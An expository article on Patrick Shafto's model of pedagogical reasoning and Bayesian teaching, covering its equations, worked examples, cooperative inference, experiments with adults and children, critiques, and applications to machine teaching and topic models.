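# Patrick Shafto's research on pedagogical reasoning and Bayesian teaching

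## How the model links a teacher's choices to a learner's inferences

Pedagogical reasoning is the reasoning people do when one of them teaches another by example. The teacher chooses examples that will bring the learner to the right idea, and the learner infers that idea knowing that the teacher picked the examples to help. Patrick Shafto and his colleagues built a mathematical model of this exchange. Bayesian teaching grew out of this model as a method of choosing examples in proportion to how strongly they would lead a learner to a target idea.

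The work goes back to *Teaching Games*, a paper for the 2008 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, in which Shafto and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman asked what a learner should conclude from an example that someone chose on purpose. Most theories of learning treat examples as if they reached the learner at random, and many don't specify where examples come from, but teachers choose the examples they give.

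Shafto came to the question as a psychologist. On his old staff page at the University of Louisville, *Patrick Shafto, PhD*, he announced that he would move in the fall of 2015 from a post in psychology and computer science there to Rutgers University–Newark. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, lists him on its profile page, *Patrick Shafto*, as a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers who joined the agency as a program manager in September 2023.

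### What the learner assumes about the examples

The model treats learning as a revision of degrees of belief. A learner has a set of hypotheses, the ideas that might turn out to be right, and gives each one a prior, its probability before any example arrives. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after the examples. In words: multiply the prior of each hypothesis by how probable the examples would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. In symbols, with h for a hypothesis and d for the examples,

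P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / Σ P(d|h′) P(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ under consideration. The term P(d|h), the likelihood, depends on how the learner thinks the examples came about. This belief is the learner's sampling assumption, and it can change the conclusion even when the examples and the prior stay the same.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, explain the point with the word "cat" and a room of objects. Suppose the room holds twenty things, including two cats, a dog, a parrot and a goldfish. A learner hears an unfamiliar word and thinks it equally likely to mean "cat" or "animal". A speaker points to one of the cats and says the word applies to it.

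Under weak sampling, the speaker picks one of the twenty things at random and then says truthfully whether the word applies. The chance of picking this cat is 1/20 whichever meaning is right, so the learner's belief stays at one half for each. Under strong sampling, the speaker picks at random from only the things to which the word applies. The chance of picking this cat is then 1/2 if the word means "cat" and 1/5 if it means "animal", so the posterior for "cat" rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. In general, strong sampling favors narrow hypotheses because each member of a smaller set is more likely to be picked.

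The speaker is not trying to help in either case. A teacher who meant "animal" would probably point to the goldfish or the dog, since a cat would leave the learner wondering whether the word meant only "cat". A learner who understands this can take the cat as stronger evidence for "cat" than it would be under strong sampling. Under this third assumption, which Shafto and colleagues call pedagogical sampling, the teacher chooses examples because they raise the learner's belief in the right hypothesis. The choice therefore depends on the alternatives the learner might confuse with that hypothesis, which play no role in strong sampling.

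In this account, teaching affects the learner's inferences through the likelihood. The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely had proposed that children expect a teacher to convey general facts about kinds of things, which Shafto and colleagues interpret as a claim about the prior. They regard the two ideas as compatible but modeled only their own.

### Two equations that depend on each other

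The teacher in the model knows the right hypothesis and looks ahead to what the learner will make of each possible set of examples:

P_teacher(d|h) ∝ P_learner(h|d)^α

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the exponent α (alpha) sets how strongly the teacher favors the best examples. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random from everything consistent with the hypothesis, so random sampling is a special case of the model. At α = 1, the teacher chooses examples that give the right hypothesis a posterior probability of 0.8 twice as often as examples that give it 0.4. As α grows very large, the teacher uses only the examples that give the right hypothesis its highest posterior.

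Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 for every result in the paper rather than tuning it to fit their data. They preferred a soft rule to a strict one because always choosing the single best example is ideal only if the teacher knows exactly which hypotheses the learner is considering and how probable the learner finds them. A teacher who spreads the choice over several good examples loses less when wrong about the learner.

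The learner, in turn, applies Bayes' rule with the teacher's choices in the place of random sampling:

P_learner(h|d) ∝ P_teacher(d|h) P(h)

Each equation depends on the result of the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who assumes the examples are random, compute how a helpful teacher would choose examples for that learner, compute what a learner who expects that teacher would infer, and repeat until neither strategy changes. The resulting pair of strategies is a fixed point. In the first round of the cat example, a teacher who means "animal" and foresees the confusion points to this particular cat with probability 0.08, compared with 0.2 for a random speaker. A learner who expects such a teacher believes "cat" with probability 0.86.

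It would be surprising if people carried out this regress in their heads, and Shafto and colleagues do not say that they do. The theory concerns the solution of the equations, the state in which a rational teacher and a rational learner would find themselves. The authors state that a mental process with no explicit recursion might well produce it. So the finding that the predictions fitted people's choices and guesses well in the paper's three experiments bears on what people conclude, and much less on how they get there. (The Rational Speech Act model, an account of how listeners interpret a speaker's words, rests on similar mutual reasoning.)

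### The line game

The appendix to the 2014 paper has an example small enough to work by hand. The teacher has in mind a segment of a three-cell line, meaning an unbroken run of one or more cells, and shows the learner two cells, each labeled as inside or outside the segment. The learner initially considers the six possible segments equally probable. There are three ways to choose two cells and four ways to label each pair, so there are twelve labeled pairs. Each segment fits three of them.

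| Segment | Pairs that fit only this segment | Pairs that also fit another segment |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 in, 2 out; 2 out, 3 out | 1 in, 3 out (also {1,2}) |
| {2} | 1 out, 3 out | 1 out, 2 in (also {2,3}); 2 in, 3 out (also {1,2}) |
| {3} | 1 out, 2 out; 2 out, 3 in | 1 out, 3 in (also {2,3}) |
| {1,2} | none | 1 in, 2 in (also {1,2,3}); 1 in, 3 out (also {1}); 2 in, 3 out (also {2}) |
| {2,3} | none | 1 out, 2 in (also {2}); 1 out, 3 in (also {3}); 2 in, 3 in (also {1,2,3}) |
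| {1,2,3} | 1 in, 3 in | 1 in, 2 in (also {1,2}); 2 in, 3 in (also {2,3}) |

Suppose the true segment is the full one, {1,2,3}. A learner who assumes the examples are random and sees the two ends, 1 and 3, is certain of the full segment because no other segment contains both. After seeing either of the other two pairs, that learner gives the full segment a probability of 1/2. With α = 1, the teacher therefore picks the end pair with probability 1/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.25, whereas a random choice would give each pair a probability of 1/3.

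So far the teacher is helpful, but the learner does not know it. The effect of the recursion is easiest to see with the pair "cell 1 in, cell 3 out", which fits both {1} and {1,2}. A learner who assumes the examples are random considers the two equally likely. A teacher of {1} has two other pairs that identify {1} to this learner with certainty, and so chooses each of those with probability 1/2.5 = 0.4 and the ambiguous pair with probability 0.2. A teacher of {1,2} has three pairs, all ambiguous. Each leads this learner to the right answer with probability 1/2, so the teacher chooses each with probability 1/3.

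Applying the learner's equation a second time gives {1} a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.333) = 0.375, and {1,2} the remaining 0.625. A third pass gives 0.309 and 0.691. Later passes make smaller changes, and {1} still has a probability of about 0.14 at the tenth. In the limit, its probability falls to zero. The pair is equally consistent with {1} and {1,2}, but it comes to mean {1,2} because a teacher of {1} has clearer pairs to use.

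In the same limit, "cell 1 in, cell 2 in" still leaves the learner evenly divided between {1,2} and {1,2,3}. By then each of those segments has exactly one pair that identifies it, but a teacher with α = 1 continues to use the less clear pairs half of the time. Averaged over the six segments, a learner who guesses in proportion to belief is right 5/6 of the time at the fixed point, compared with 2/3 when the pairs are random and the learner takes them to be random.

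### Several solutions to the same equations

The model's main formal weakness is that its equations can have more than one solution and don't favor any one of them. Suppose there are two hypotheses and two examples, and both examples are true of both hypotheses. One solution is a teacher who uses the first example for the first hypothesis and the second for the second, paired with a learner who interprets them that way. The opposite convention is also a solution, and so is a teacher who picks at random, paired with a learner who learns nothing.

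The line game has the same problem. One of its solutions is a perfect code, in which each of the twelve pairs identifies a single segment. In this code, "cell 1 in, cell 2 in" means {1,2}, since a teacher of the full segment always marks both ends. Iteration from random examples with α = 1 never reaches this code. A teacher with a very large α would reach it after a single pass, by using only the clearest pair from the start. Both α and the starting point therefore affect which convention emerges and how good it is.

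Shafto and colleagues handle the problem by specifying a distribution from which the teacher starts. They use random sampling, which is weak sampling when examples can fall outside the concept and strong sampling when all examples must be members of it. This seems a natural choice for strangers who have no history of signaling to each other, but it is an extra assumption. To get a prediction from the model, a researcher has to supply the hypotheses, the possible examples, a prior that teacher and learner share, and this starting distribution.

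### Cooperative inference as matrix scaling

Shafto's group at Rutgers later put the iteration on firmer mathematical ground, under the name cooperative inference. The first step was to recognize a familiar procedure in it. Write the starting probabilities as a matrix, a table of numbers with one row for each possible set of examples and one column for each hypothesis. Let α be 1, let all hypotheses be equally probable, and let the teacher have no advance preference among the examples. The learner's step then divides every row by its sum, and the teacher's step divides every column by its sum. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, identified this alternation, for square matrices, as the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which dates from the 1960s. (Machine teaching, the search for the best training set for a known learner, resembles a single step of it with a teacher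 who always takes the best option.)

Their simplest case has two hypotheses and two examples. The first example fits both hypotheses and the second fits only the second hypothesis, so the rows of the matrix are (1, 1) and (0, 1). After k passes, a learner who sees the first example believes the first hypothesis with probability 1 − 1/(2k), which is 1/2 after one pass, 3/4 after two and 0.95 after ten. In the limit, the learner is certain of the first hypothesis, because a teacher of the second would have used the second example.

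Yang and colleagues proved two general results about square matrices. First, the iteration converges if every hypothesis can be matched with a different example that is possible under it. Such a matching is called a positive diagonal. Second, for matrices that meet this condition, the cooperative index, which is the average probability that the learner recovers the hypothesis the teacher meant, reaches 1 exactly when there is only one such matching, or equivalently, when the rows and columns can be reordered so that all entries on one side of the main diagonal are zero.

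That condition is demanding because it requires some examples to be impossible under some hypotheses. If a learner allows for noise that could produce any example under any hypothesis, every matching is possible and the index stays below 1. Yang and colleagues illustrated this with curve fitting, where only an error distribution with hard limits gave perfect communication at every signal strength they tried.

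The line game's matrix has twelve rows and six columns, so a theorem about square matrices does not cover it. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, proved that the iteration converges for every rectangular matrix of non-negative numbers with no all-zero row or column, and so for any model with finitely many hypotheses and examples. The result still depends on the starting matrix, and different starting matrices can lead to different conventions.

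The same paper also considers teachers and learners who start from different matrices. The equations assume a shared starting matrix, which real pairs of people will rarely have. For square matrices and equal priors, the limit of the iteration changes continuously with the starting matrix, a result Wang and colleagues took from earlier work by Sinkhorn. If the teacher's and learner's starting matrices are close enough, their final strategies will therefore nearly match.

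How small a change must be to have little effect depends on the case. In one three-by-three example, raising an entry from 1 to 1.5 moved no entry of the limit by more than 0.034. Changing a zero to 0.5, so that one party thought possible what the other had ruled out, moved an entry by 0.155. No single factor bounds such effects for all matrices, so the stability guarantee is weaker in practice than it might sound.

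In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020) extended the model from a single batch of examples to teaching over many rounds. In each round, the teacher shows one example and the learner updates. Both rescale the matrix to fit the learner's new beliefs before the next example. They proved that the learner's belief converges on the true hypothesis and derived how fast it converges.

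The proof assumes that every example is possible under every hypothesis and that the learner initially gives the true hypothesis some probability. It also assumes that the teacher and learner use the same matrix, up to a rescaling of its rows and columns, and that the teacher knows the learner's prior. In simulations with randomly generated matrices, cooperation was faster on average than ordinary Bayesian learning at every size tested. For square matrices with more than 17 rows, it was faster in all hundred million matrices sampled at each size.

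When the teacher is wrong about the learner's prior, the proof no longer applies and teaching can fail. The teacher keeps a running estimate of the learner's beliefs. Once that estimate settles on the truth, the teacher has no reason to prefer any example and picks among them with equal probability. The real learner may still be undecided, but continues to interpret these arbitrary examples as carefully chosen. Such a learner drifts toward certainty about some hypothesis, which may be the wrong one. An ordinary Bayesian learner with the same prior, who receives random examples and treats them as random, learns more slowly but eventually reaches the truth.

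From simulations with three and four hypotheses, Wang and colleagues conjectured that the learner's chance of failure stays below the distance between the learner's prior and the teacher's estimate of it, divided by the probability that this estimate gives to the true hypothesis. If the two priors differ by less than 0.05 and the teacher's estimate gives the true hypothesis a probability of 0.5, the learner should succeed more than nine times in ten. The conjecture was unproved when the paper appeared. Wang and colleagues studied teachers and learners who start from different matrices only through simulations, in which the success rate fell slowly for some kinds of mismatch and steeply for others.

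## What experiments with adults and children found, and how other researchers responded

The equations describe an ideal teacher and an ideal learner. To test how closely people match them, Shafto and colleagues ran three experiments for the 2014 paper, each with a different kind of concept. In these "teaching games", participants who knew a concept chose examples of it, and others guessed the concept from examples.

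### Rectangles, line lengths and causal networks

In the first experiment, 73 students played with rectangles on a board. Teachers saw a rectangle and clicked on two points, which the computer marked as inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will put inside points in the corners, because two opposite corners determine the rectangle, and outside points just beyond the edge, where they rule out slightly larger rectangles. The 18 students who taught followed both predictions. After a correction for area, 87% of their inside points fell in the corner regions, compared with 50% expected from random clicking. Of their outside points, 97% fell in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle, compared with an expected third.

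Learners saw two labeled points and drew a rectangle. When both points were labeled as inside, learners who believed that a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, while a comparison group without a teacher did not. This result supports the model less strongly than the teachers' choices do, since strong sampling also favors tight rectangles, as Shafto and colleagues acknowledge.

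The second experiment separates the two assumptions better. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 cards, each with a line between 8 and 22 millimeters long, and picked three to teach someone how the lengths varied. Nearly half picked one of the six shortest lines, one of the six longest and one of the 15 in between. A random draw of three cards would produce that combination about 18% of the time.

Another 84 people then saw three cards and judged whether new lines belonged to the same category. Some saw cards that a teacher had picked, and others saw random cards. Whichever cards people saw, the experimenters told some that a teacher had picked the cards and others that the cards were random. People who thought a teacher had picked the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths. The model predicts this because a teacher would use the cards to mark the ends of the range. Strong sampling does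 not predict it, since even the random cards came from inside the category. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because the same cards appeared with both descriptions.

The third experiment, with 86 students, used small causal networks. Each network had three variables with invented names that could switch each other on, though not reliably. A teacher chose two switches to flip to show a learner how the variables were connected. Under the model, the best lesson is to flip each cause once if two variables each cause the third, and to flip the first and second variables if the three form a chain. If one variable causes the other two, no pair of flips is enough to identify the network, and the model predicts that teachers will mostly flip the common cause twice. The 30 teachers' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96, 0.94 and 0.97 for the three networks, but each correlation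 is based on only six possible pairs of flips.

A teacher's intentions matter most to learners when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a teacher flips the same one of three variables twice, and all three come on each time. A common cause and a chain explain this equally well. But a teacher showing a chain would have used the second flip to show the second link, so the learner should conclude that the variable is a common cause.

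Learners matched the predictions less consistently than teachers did. In the rectangle and causal experiments, some learners had first played the teacher and others had not. Those who had taught first showed all three predicted effects with rectangles and all four with causal networks, while the others showed only two in each experiment. When given one point inside the rectangle and one outside, learners who had not taught tended to draw rectangles that left the inside point away from the corners, contrary to the prediction.

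Shafto and colleagues suggest that people with teaching experience store, or "cache", the examples they would use to teach each concept. As learners, they can then recall these examples instead of working through the mutual reasoning from scratch. If so, people should match the model more closely in subjects they have taught, though the paper did not test this.

The experiments have other weak points. No participant had a partner in the room, and in the rectangle task the experimenters generated the points that learners thought came from a teacher. The comparison group in that task picked its own points, so it differed from the other groups in both its evidence and its beliefs about the source of that evidence. According to the paper's discussion, the comparison groups showed none of the predicted effects, but in its results for the causal task, learners who believed the flips came from someone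 exploring the network showed one of the four effects. Learners who had not taught but believed the flips came from a teacher preferred a common cause more strongly than this group did, though the difference was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

Shafto and colleagues also applied the model to older data that seem to contradict the rectangle result. In 1997, Judith Avrahami and colleagues had asked adults to teach categories of semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line, and the adults preferred examples far from the category boundary. The model reproduces this pattern if the researcher assumes that the learner sees the shapes imprecisely, because an example near the boundary is then easy to mistake for a member of the other category. The assumption is reasonable, but it means the model can predict that teachers will choose examples near a boundary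 or far from it, depending on what the researcher assumes about the learner.

### What children conclude from a short lesson

The model also makes the less obvious prediction that a lesson can make children explore less. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested this with a toy made of colored pipes that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. The first experiment involved 85 preschoolers, mostly four and five years old, at a science museum.

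One group of children got a lesson in which an adult said she would show how her toy worked, then pulled a tube twice to make it squeak. A second group got the same lesson, but the adult left right afterwards to deal with something she had forgotten. For a third group, the adult seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth group saw no demonstration. Each child then played with the toy alone. The second experiment, with 64 other children, repeated the lesson and added three new situations.

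| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Lesson | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Lesson, then an interruption | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| Lesson | 3.13 | 0.50 |
| Lesson to another child | 3.94 | 0.75 |
| Lesson to the child's parent | 5.31 | 1.31 |
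| Adult squeaking the toy for her own pleasure | 5.13 | 1.00 |

In the first experiment, children who had the uninterrupted lesson found fewer of the other functions. They spent 68% of their playtime on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident.

The model explains this by treating the teacher's failure to show other functions as evidence that there are none. Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to have one function or two, and that a teacher with a two-function toy could show one or both. A child who drew no conclusion from a missing demonstration would give the two-function hypothesis a probability of 1/2 after seeing one function and 1 after seeing both. With α = 1, a teacher who foresees this shows both functions two-thirds of the time. A child who expects such a teacher, and sees only one function, gives the one-function hypothesis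 a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Further passes raise this probability.

An adult who doesn't know the toy, or who has to stop early, gives no such evidence. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because those children saw the same demonstration and heard the same words as the taught children. However, the statistical tests pooled the three comparison groups, so they do not show that the taught children differed from each group separately.

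Bonawitz and colleagues designed the second experiment partly to compare this account with Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy, in which signals such as making eye contact and saying the child's name lead a child to expect general facts. Some of the evidence for that theory comes from ten-month-olds who watched an adult hide a toy several times under one container and then under another. Infants often keep searching under the first container, but they did so less when the adult had not given these signals. Csibra and Gergely's group took this to mean that infants who were given the signals had learned that toys belong under the first container.

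Children who overheard a lesson to another child explored about as little as those who were taught directly, while children who overheard a lesson to their parent explored widely. These results fit the Bayesian account, in which the effect of a lesson depends on whether the teacher chose the demonstration for someone whose beliefs resemble the listening child's. If a lesson limited exploration only when the adult directed teaching signals at the child, an overheard lesson should have had little effect in either case.

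Bonawitz and colleagues could not entirely rule out that the children paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent, but they note that children learned the squeak equally well in both cases. It is also unclear whether the children thought that adults know more or less about toys than they do.

Bonawitz and colleagues, too, regard the two theories as compatible. Eye contact and similar signals are good signs that someone is teaching, and may have helped the overhearing children to recognize a lesson. Natural pedagogy is also a theory about infants, and by preschool age children may have learned that people can teach them without addressing them. The researchers don't conclude that teaching is bad for children. A teacher who knows and shows all four of the toy's functions leaves little to discover, but a teacher who knows only one function might do better to let the child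 explore first.

### Language, ignorance and deception

The Rational Speech Act model of language goes back to a 2012 paper by the psychologist Michael Frank and Goodman, in which a speaker uses a single word to pick out an object for a listener. Shafto and colleagues distinguish it from their own model on the grounds that speakers often want to pick out a particular thing and use words with conventional meanings, while teachers want to convey a general concept and use examples that are informative even to a learner who ignores the teacher's intentions. The 2014 paper left a more exact comparison of the two models for later work.

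In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank include teaching in a wider account of how people learn from others' actions. In one of their examples, Bob presses two buttons at once and a light comes on. The light might need only the first button, only the second, or both. If Bob pressed at random, these three possibilities remain equally likely. If he knows how the box works and wants the light on, he has to press both buttons when both are necessary, but pressing both is only one of his two options when a single button is enough, so the probability that both are necessary rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It rises further if Bob is teaching, because a teacher would have pressed only one button if one were enough.

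Developmental psychologists have adopted this approach. The review *Cognitive foundations of distinctively human social learning and teaching* traces children's abilities as both learners and teachers to probabilistic inference guided by an intuitive understanding of how other people think, plan and act.

The original model assumes a teacher who is knowledgeable and helpful, and later work relaxed both assumptions. In *Not by number alone*, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues cite experiments showing that children judge teachers by what they omit. Six- and seven-year-olds gave lower ratings to a teacher who showed one of a toy's several functions than to one who showed the only function of a simpler toy. Bass and colleagues extended the model to teachers who don't know everything and to facts of unequal value. The teacher in their model weighs the value of what the learner gains against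 the effort of showing it. The exponent α now measures the teacher's quality, which an observer infers from what the teacher knew and showed.

They tested this on 1,024 adults, after excluding 462 others who failed questions about the story. Each participant saw a cartoon of someone who discovers some or all of a gadget's functions and then teaches some or all of the ones he found. The gadget could tell the time, report the weather, beep and say hello. Participants rated a teacher who showed two functions more highly if he knew only those two than if he knew all four. Whether he showed the useful functions or the trivial ones affected ratings only when he had left out functions he knew. The model accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings across 15 versions of the story, with two parameters fitted to those ratings.

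Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, also studied informants who try to mislead the learner. Unlike the 2014 experiments, theirs used real partners. They adapted the line game by placing a boat behind some of three windows. The informant reveals two windows, and the learner guesses whether part of the boat is behind the third. To model deception, they set α to −1, which makes the informant favor whatever leads the learner away from the truth.

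Sixty-four students played in pairs, with 48 rounds per pair. For the largest boat, teachers revealed the two ends 98% of the time, and misleaders hid an end 99% of the time. Learners who knew their partner's aim guessed correctly 87% of the time with a teacher and 51% with a misleader. No choice identifies a two-window boat with certainty. For these boats, the teachers' choices looked random as a group, but individual teachers became consistent over the game. Three of 15 made the same choice in all of the first three rounds, compared with 12 of 15 in the last three, and their partners' guesses improved. These pairs had apparently developed their own convention, which a model solved once for two strangers does not describe.

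In a second experiment, learners did not know whether their partner was helping. They rated their partners from −10 (deceptive) to 10 (helpful), giving teachers an average of 3.94 and misleaders −2.47. So learners could infer their partner's intent from the examples and their own results. However, Warner and colleagues dropped 15 pairs who seemed to have misunderstood the game and analyzed only 31.

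### Do teachers think about the learner?

The main objection to Shafto's model concerns how well its teacher knows the learner. Real teachers are often unsure what a learner believes and have to find out, but the model gives the teacher no way to ask. In *Ask or Tell*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis (2020) had 50 people guide a computer program that played a student building a tower of colored blocks. The teachers knew that the blocks had started in one of two arrangements, but not which one. They lost a point for each question or instruction. Starting with a question was the best move in half of the rounds, but people did so in 82.6% of them and scored lower than an optimal planner as a result.

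Other teachers reason less about the learner than teachers in the model do. Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, compared mentalizing, in which a teacher works out what the learner knows and acts on it, with rules of thumb that take less effort. In their task, a learner moves down through a network of circles, collecting the points in each circle on the route, but knows only some of the links between circles. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, then reveals one link.

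In an example from the instructions, the learner earns 4 points by a route that ends in a circle worth 1. A link from the second-to-last circle to one worth 3 would have brought the total to 6. A mentalizing teacher realizes that the learner would have taken that link if they had known about it, and reveals it. A teacher who follows the rule of thumb reveals the link that joins the circles with the most points, whatever the learner did.

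Some participants' choices fitted mentalizing and others' fitted simple rules. In a second experiment, people adapted their strategy to the environment. In a third, before teaching, some participants had to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know. These participants taught better, even after they no longer had to mark links. People can evidently reason about a learner but often avoid the effort. This matters for the 2014 results because a model can fit a group's choices well even when some of the teachers are doing something else.

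Brain imaging provides some support for mentalizing. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned 28 people while they chose examples to teach others the answers to abstract questions. The researchers linked the learner's beliefs to activity in brain regions that people use to think about other minds.

Learners also economize when deciding whether to watch others. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had people play a treasure-hunting game in which they could explore or use turns to watch other characters. Players watched when a character's route was likely to reveal something useful, and hardly at all when they could explore easily. A model that weighs the value of watching against the turns it takes predicted their choices with correlations of 0.90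 to 0.95 across four experiments.

*The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (*Evolutionary Anthropology*, 2026) makes the objection more general. It argues that explanations based on theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states, confuse the function of teaching with the way teachers carry it out. Some animals teach by simple rules of thumb. The criticism applies to the model as a description of thought more than to its equations. But rules of thumb do not always lead to the same lesson as mentalizing. For the network task, Harootonian and colleagues built some networks in which the rule about points picks a much worse link than mentalizing does.

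A task in which people taught better than the model poses a different kind of challenge. In *Teaching and learning generalizable abstractions*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked 151 people to teach three short patterns, or motifs, by making one ten-bead necklace in two colors that contained all three. For example, if the colors are written as 0 and 1 and the motifs are 000, 11 and 001, the necklace 0000000111 is consistent with 13 wrong sets of motifs, and 0001100011 with 46. The model therefore favors the first necklace.

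The model predicted people's necklaces better than random choice among all valid necklaces did. But people made simpler necklaces than the model, and adding a penalty for complexity to the model did not close the gap. Ham and colleagues then showed human, model and random necklaces to 295 learners, who did not know which were which. Learners identified the most motifs from the human necklaces, fewer from the model's and fewest from the random ones, though the average was only about one motif in three. When learners made new necklaces, the human examples helped, but the model's helped no more than random ones. Ham and colleagues suggest that human teachers may allow for learners who read a necklace from left to right or make mistakes in picking out motifs, neither of which the model's learner does.

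*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, April 2026) applied the same kind of analysis to twelve language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by giving them the network task. Each complete run covered 40 networks and counted as one simulated teacher, and most models did 30 to 40 runs. Human scores on this task form two clusters, a higher one for people who mentalize and a lower one for people who use rules of thumb. Most of the language models scored in the higher range, and a Bayesian teacher who infers what the learner is missing best explained their choices. Most also did worse on the same networks that people did worse on.

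The language models could mark the links that the learner probably didn't know, but this extra step, which had helped people, did not reliably improve the models' teaching, and some taught worse afterwards. Harootonian and colleagues caution that a close match to the Bayesian teacher does not show that a language model represents what the learner knows. The model may have learned to map routes and points directly to good links, which would produce the same choices. They propose testing this with networks in which such shortcuts fail and with learners who plan in unfamiliar ways.

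## Choosing examples for machines and for the people who use them

Researchers can also use the teacher's half of the model to choose data. This is similar to machine teaching, which the computer scientist Xiaojin Zhu (2015) presents in *Machine Teaching* as the inverse of machine learning. Machine learning produces a model from data, whereas machine teaching starts with a target model and a known learning algorithm and looks for the best training data.

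### Finding data for a known learner

Machine teaching can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose 1,000 numbered points lie on a line, where every point from some threshold onward is positive and every earlier point is negative. A learner who gets the labels of random points needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the threshold exactly. A learner who chooses which points to ask about can halve the remaining range each time, and so needs about log₂(1,000), or 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, the last negative point and the first positive one, however long the line is. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a continuous line. The smallest number of examples that identifies a target is its teaching dimension, which *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) extends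 to several standard algorithms.

These savings depend on the teacher knowing how the learner learns. Suppose a learner fits a line through the origin and, as many algorithms do, shrinks its slope toward zero. From one point (x, y), it estimates the slope as xy/(x² + λ), where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. To teach a slope of 1 when λ = 1, the teacher should show the point (1, 2), which lies off the true line. The learner then computes 2/(1 + 1) = 1, whereas the accurate point (1, 1) would produce a slope of only 1/2. If the teacher assumes λ = 1 but it is actually 2, the point (1, 2) produces a slope of 2/3.

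Zhu and colleagues express the general problem as a search for the data set D that minimizes

TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η TeachingCost(D)

where θ̂ is the model the learner derives from D, the risk measures how far that model is from what the teacher wants, and η sets how much the teacher cares about keeping the lesson short or easy. In *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, Zhu had earlier applied this approach to Bayesian learners.

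Optimization looks for a single best data set, whereas Bayesian teaching spreads the choice over many good ones, as a safeguard against being wrong about the learner. In practice the difference can be small, since the explanation studies described below mostly kept only sets that scored above a high cutoff. (Some recent papers on language models use "Bayesian teaching" for a different method, which trains a model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner.)

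Neither approach usually assumes that the learner knows about the teaching. Most machine teaching is designed for standard algorithms, which treat chosen data as if they were random, and applied Bayesian teaching typically stops after the teacher's first step instead of continuing to a fixed point. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) designed a learner that takes the teacher into account. In each round, the teacher picks the example from a small batch that should move the learner closest to the target. The learner then favors settings that would explain both the example's label and why the teacher chose that example over the rest of the batch. Yuan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this learner improves faster than one that ignores the teacher's choice.

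### Sampling from too many possible lessons

Bayesian teaching is much harder to compute for large collections of data than for small laboratory tasks. Turning the learner's posteriors into the teacher's probabilities requires dividing by their sum over every possible data set, and there are more than eight trillion ways to choose just five documents from a collection of 1,000. Computing each posterior requires another sum, over everything the learner might conclude from that data set.

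In *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) replaced both sums with random sampling and tried the method on topic models. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. It learns the topics from documents whose words aren't labeled by topic, so an exact calculation has to cover every assignment of words to topics. With 20 topics, a 60-word document has 20⁶⁰ assignments, or about 10⁷⁸.

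Eaves and Shafto estimated this inner sum with importance sampling, which averages over randomly drawn assignments and gives less weight to those the drawing method favors. They drew a topic for each word in turn, taking the words before it into account. In a small test, 1,000 such draws were equivalent to about 891 unweighted ones, compared with 239 when they drew topics uniformly. About a thousand draws were enough to estimate the sum for the 60-word document with a relative error of 5%.

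They used a method that avoids computing the normalizing sum over data sets. The program starts from some document, changes a few words at random, then keeps or rejects the change by comparing the teaching scores of the new and old versions. The sum is the same for both versions, so it cancels out. The scores are only estimates, but the method still samples from the right distribution if the errors average out to the same factor for every document.

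In small models, the teaching method favored documents that mixed two topics, while a typical random document used mostly one. Eaves and Shafto gave both kinds of documents to a learning program, which made smaller errors with those from the teaching method. With three topics to learn, however, this advantage had nearly disappeared by the fourth document.

Eaves and Shafto also applied the method to 1,000 film synopses with 16 topics. The best single synopsis for teaching all 16 was that of *Brokeback Mountain*, which covered many of them. For a topic about war, the method selected *Apocalypse Now*, whereas the two synopses with the highest likelihood came from dramas unrelated to war. However, a much simpler measure of how closely a synopsis's words match the war topic ranked the films similarly (an absolute correlation of 0.93). Eaves and Shafto did not test the synopses on people, and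 they acknowledged that choosing among whole books was still out of reach.

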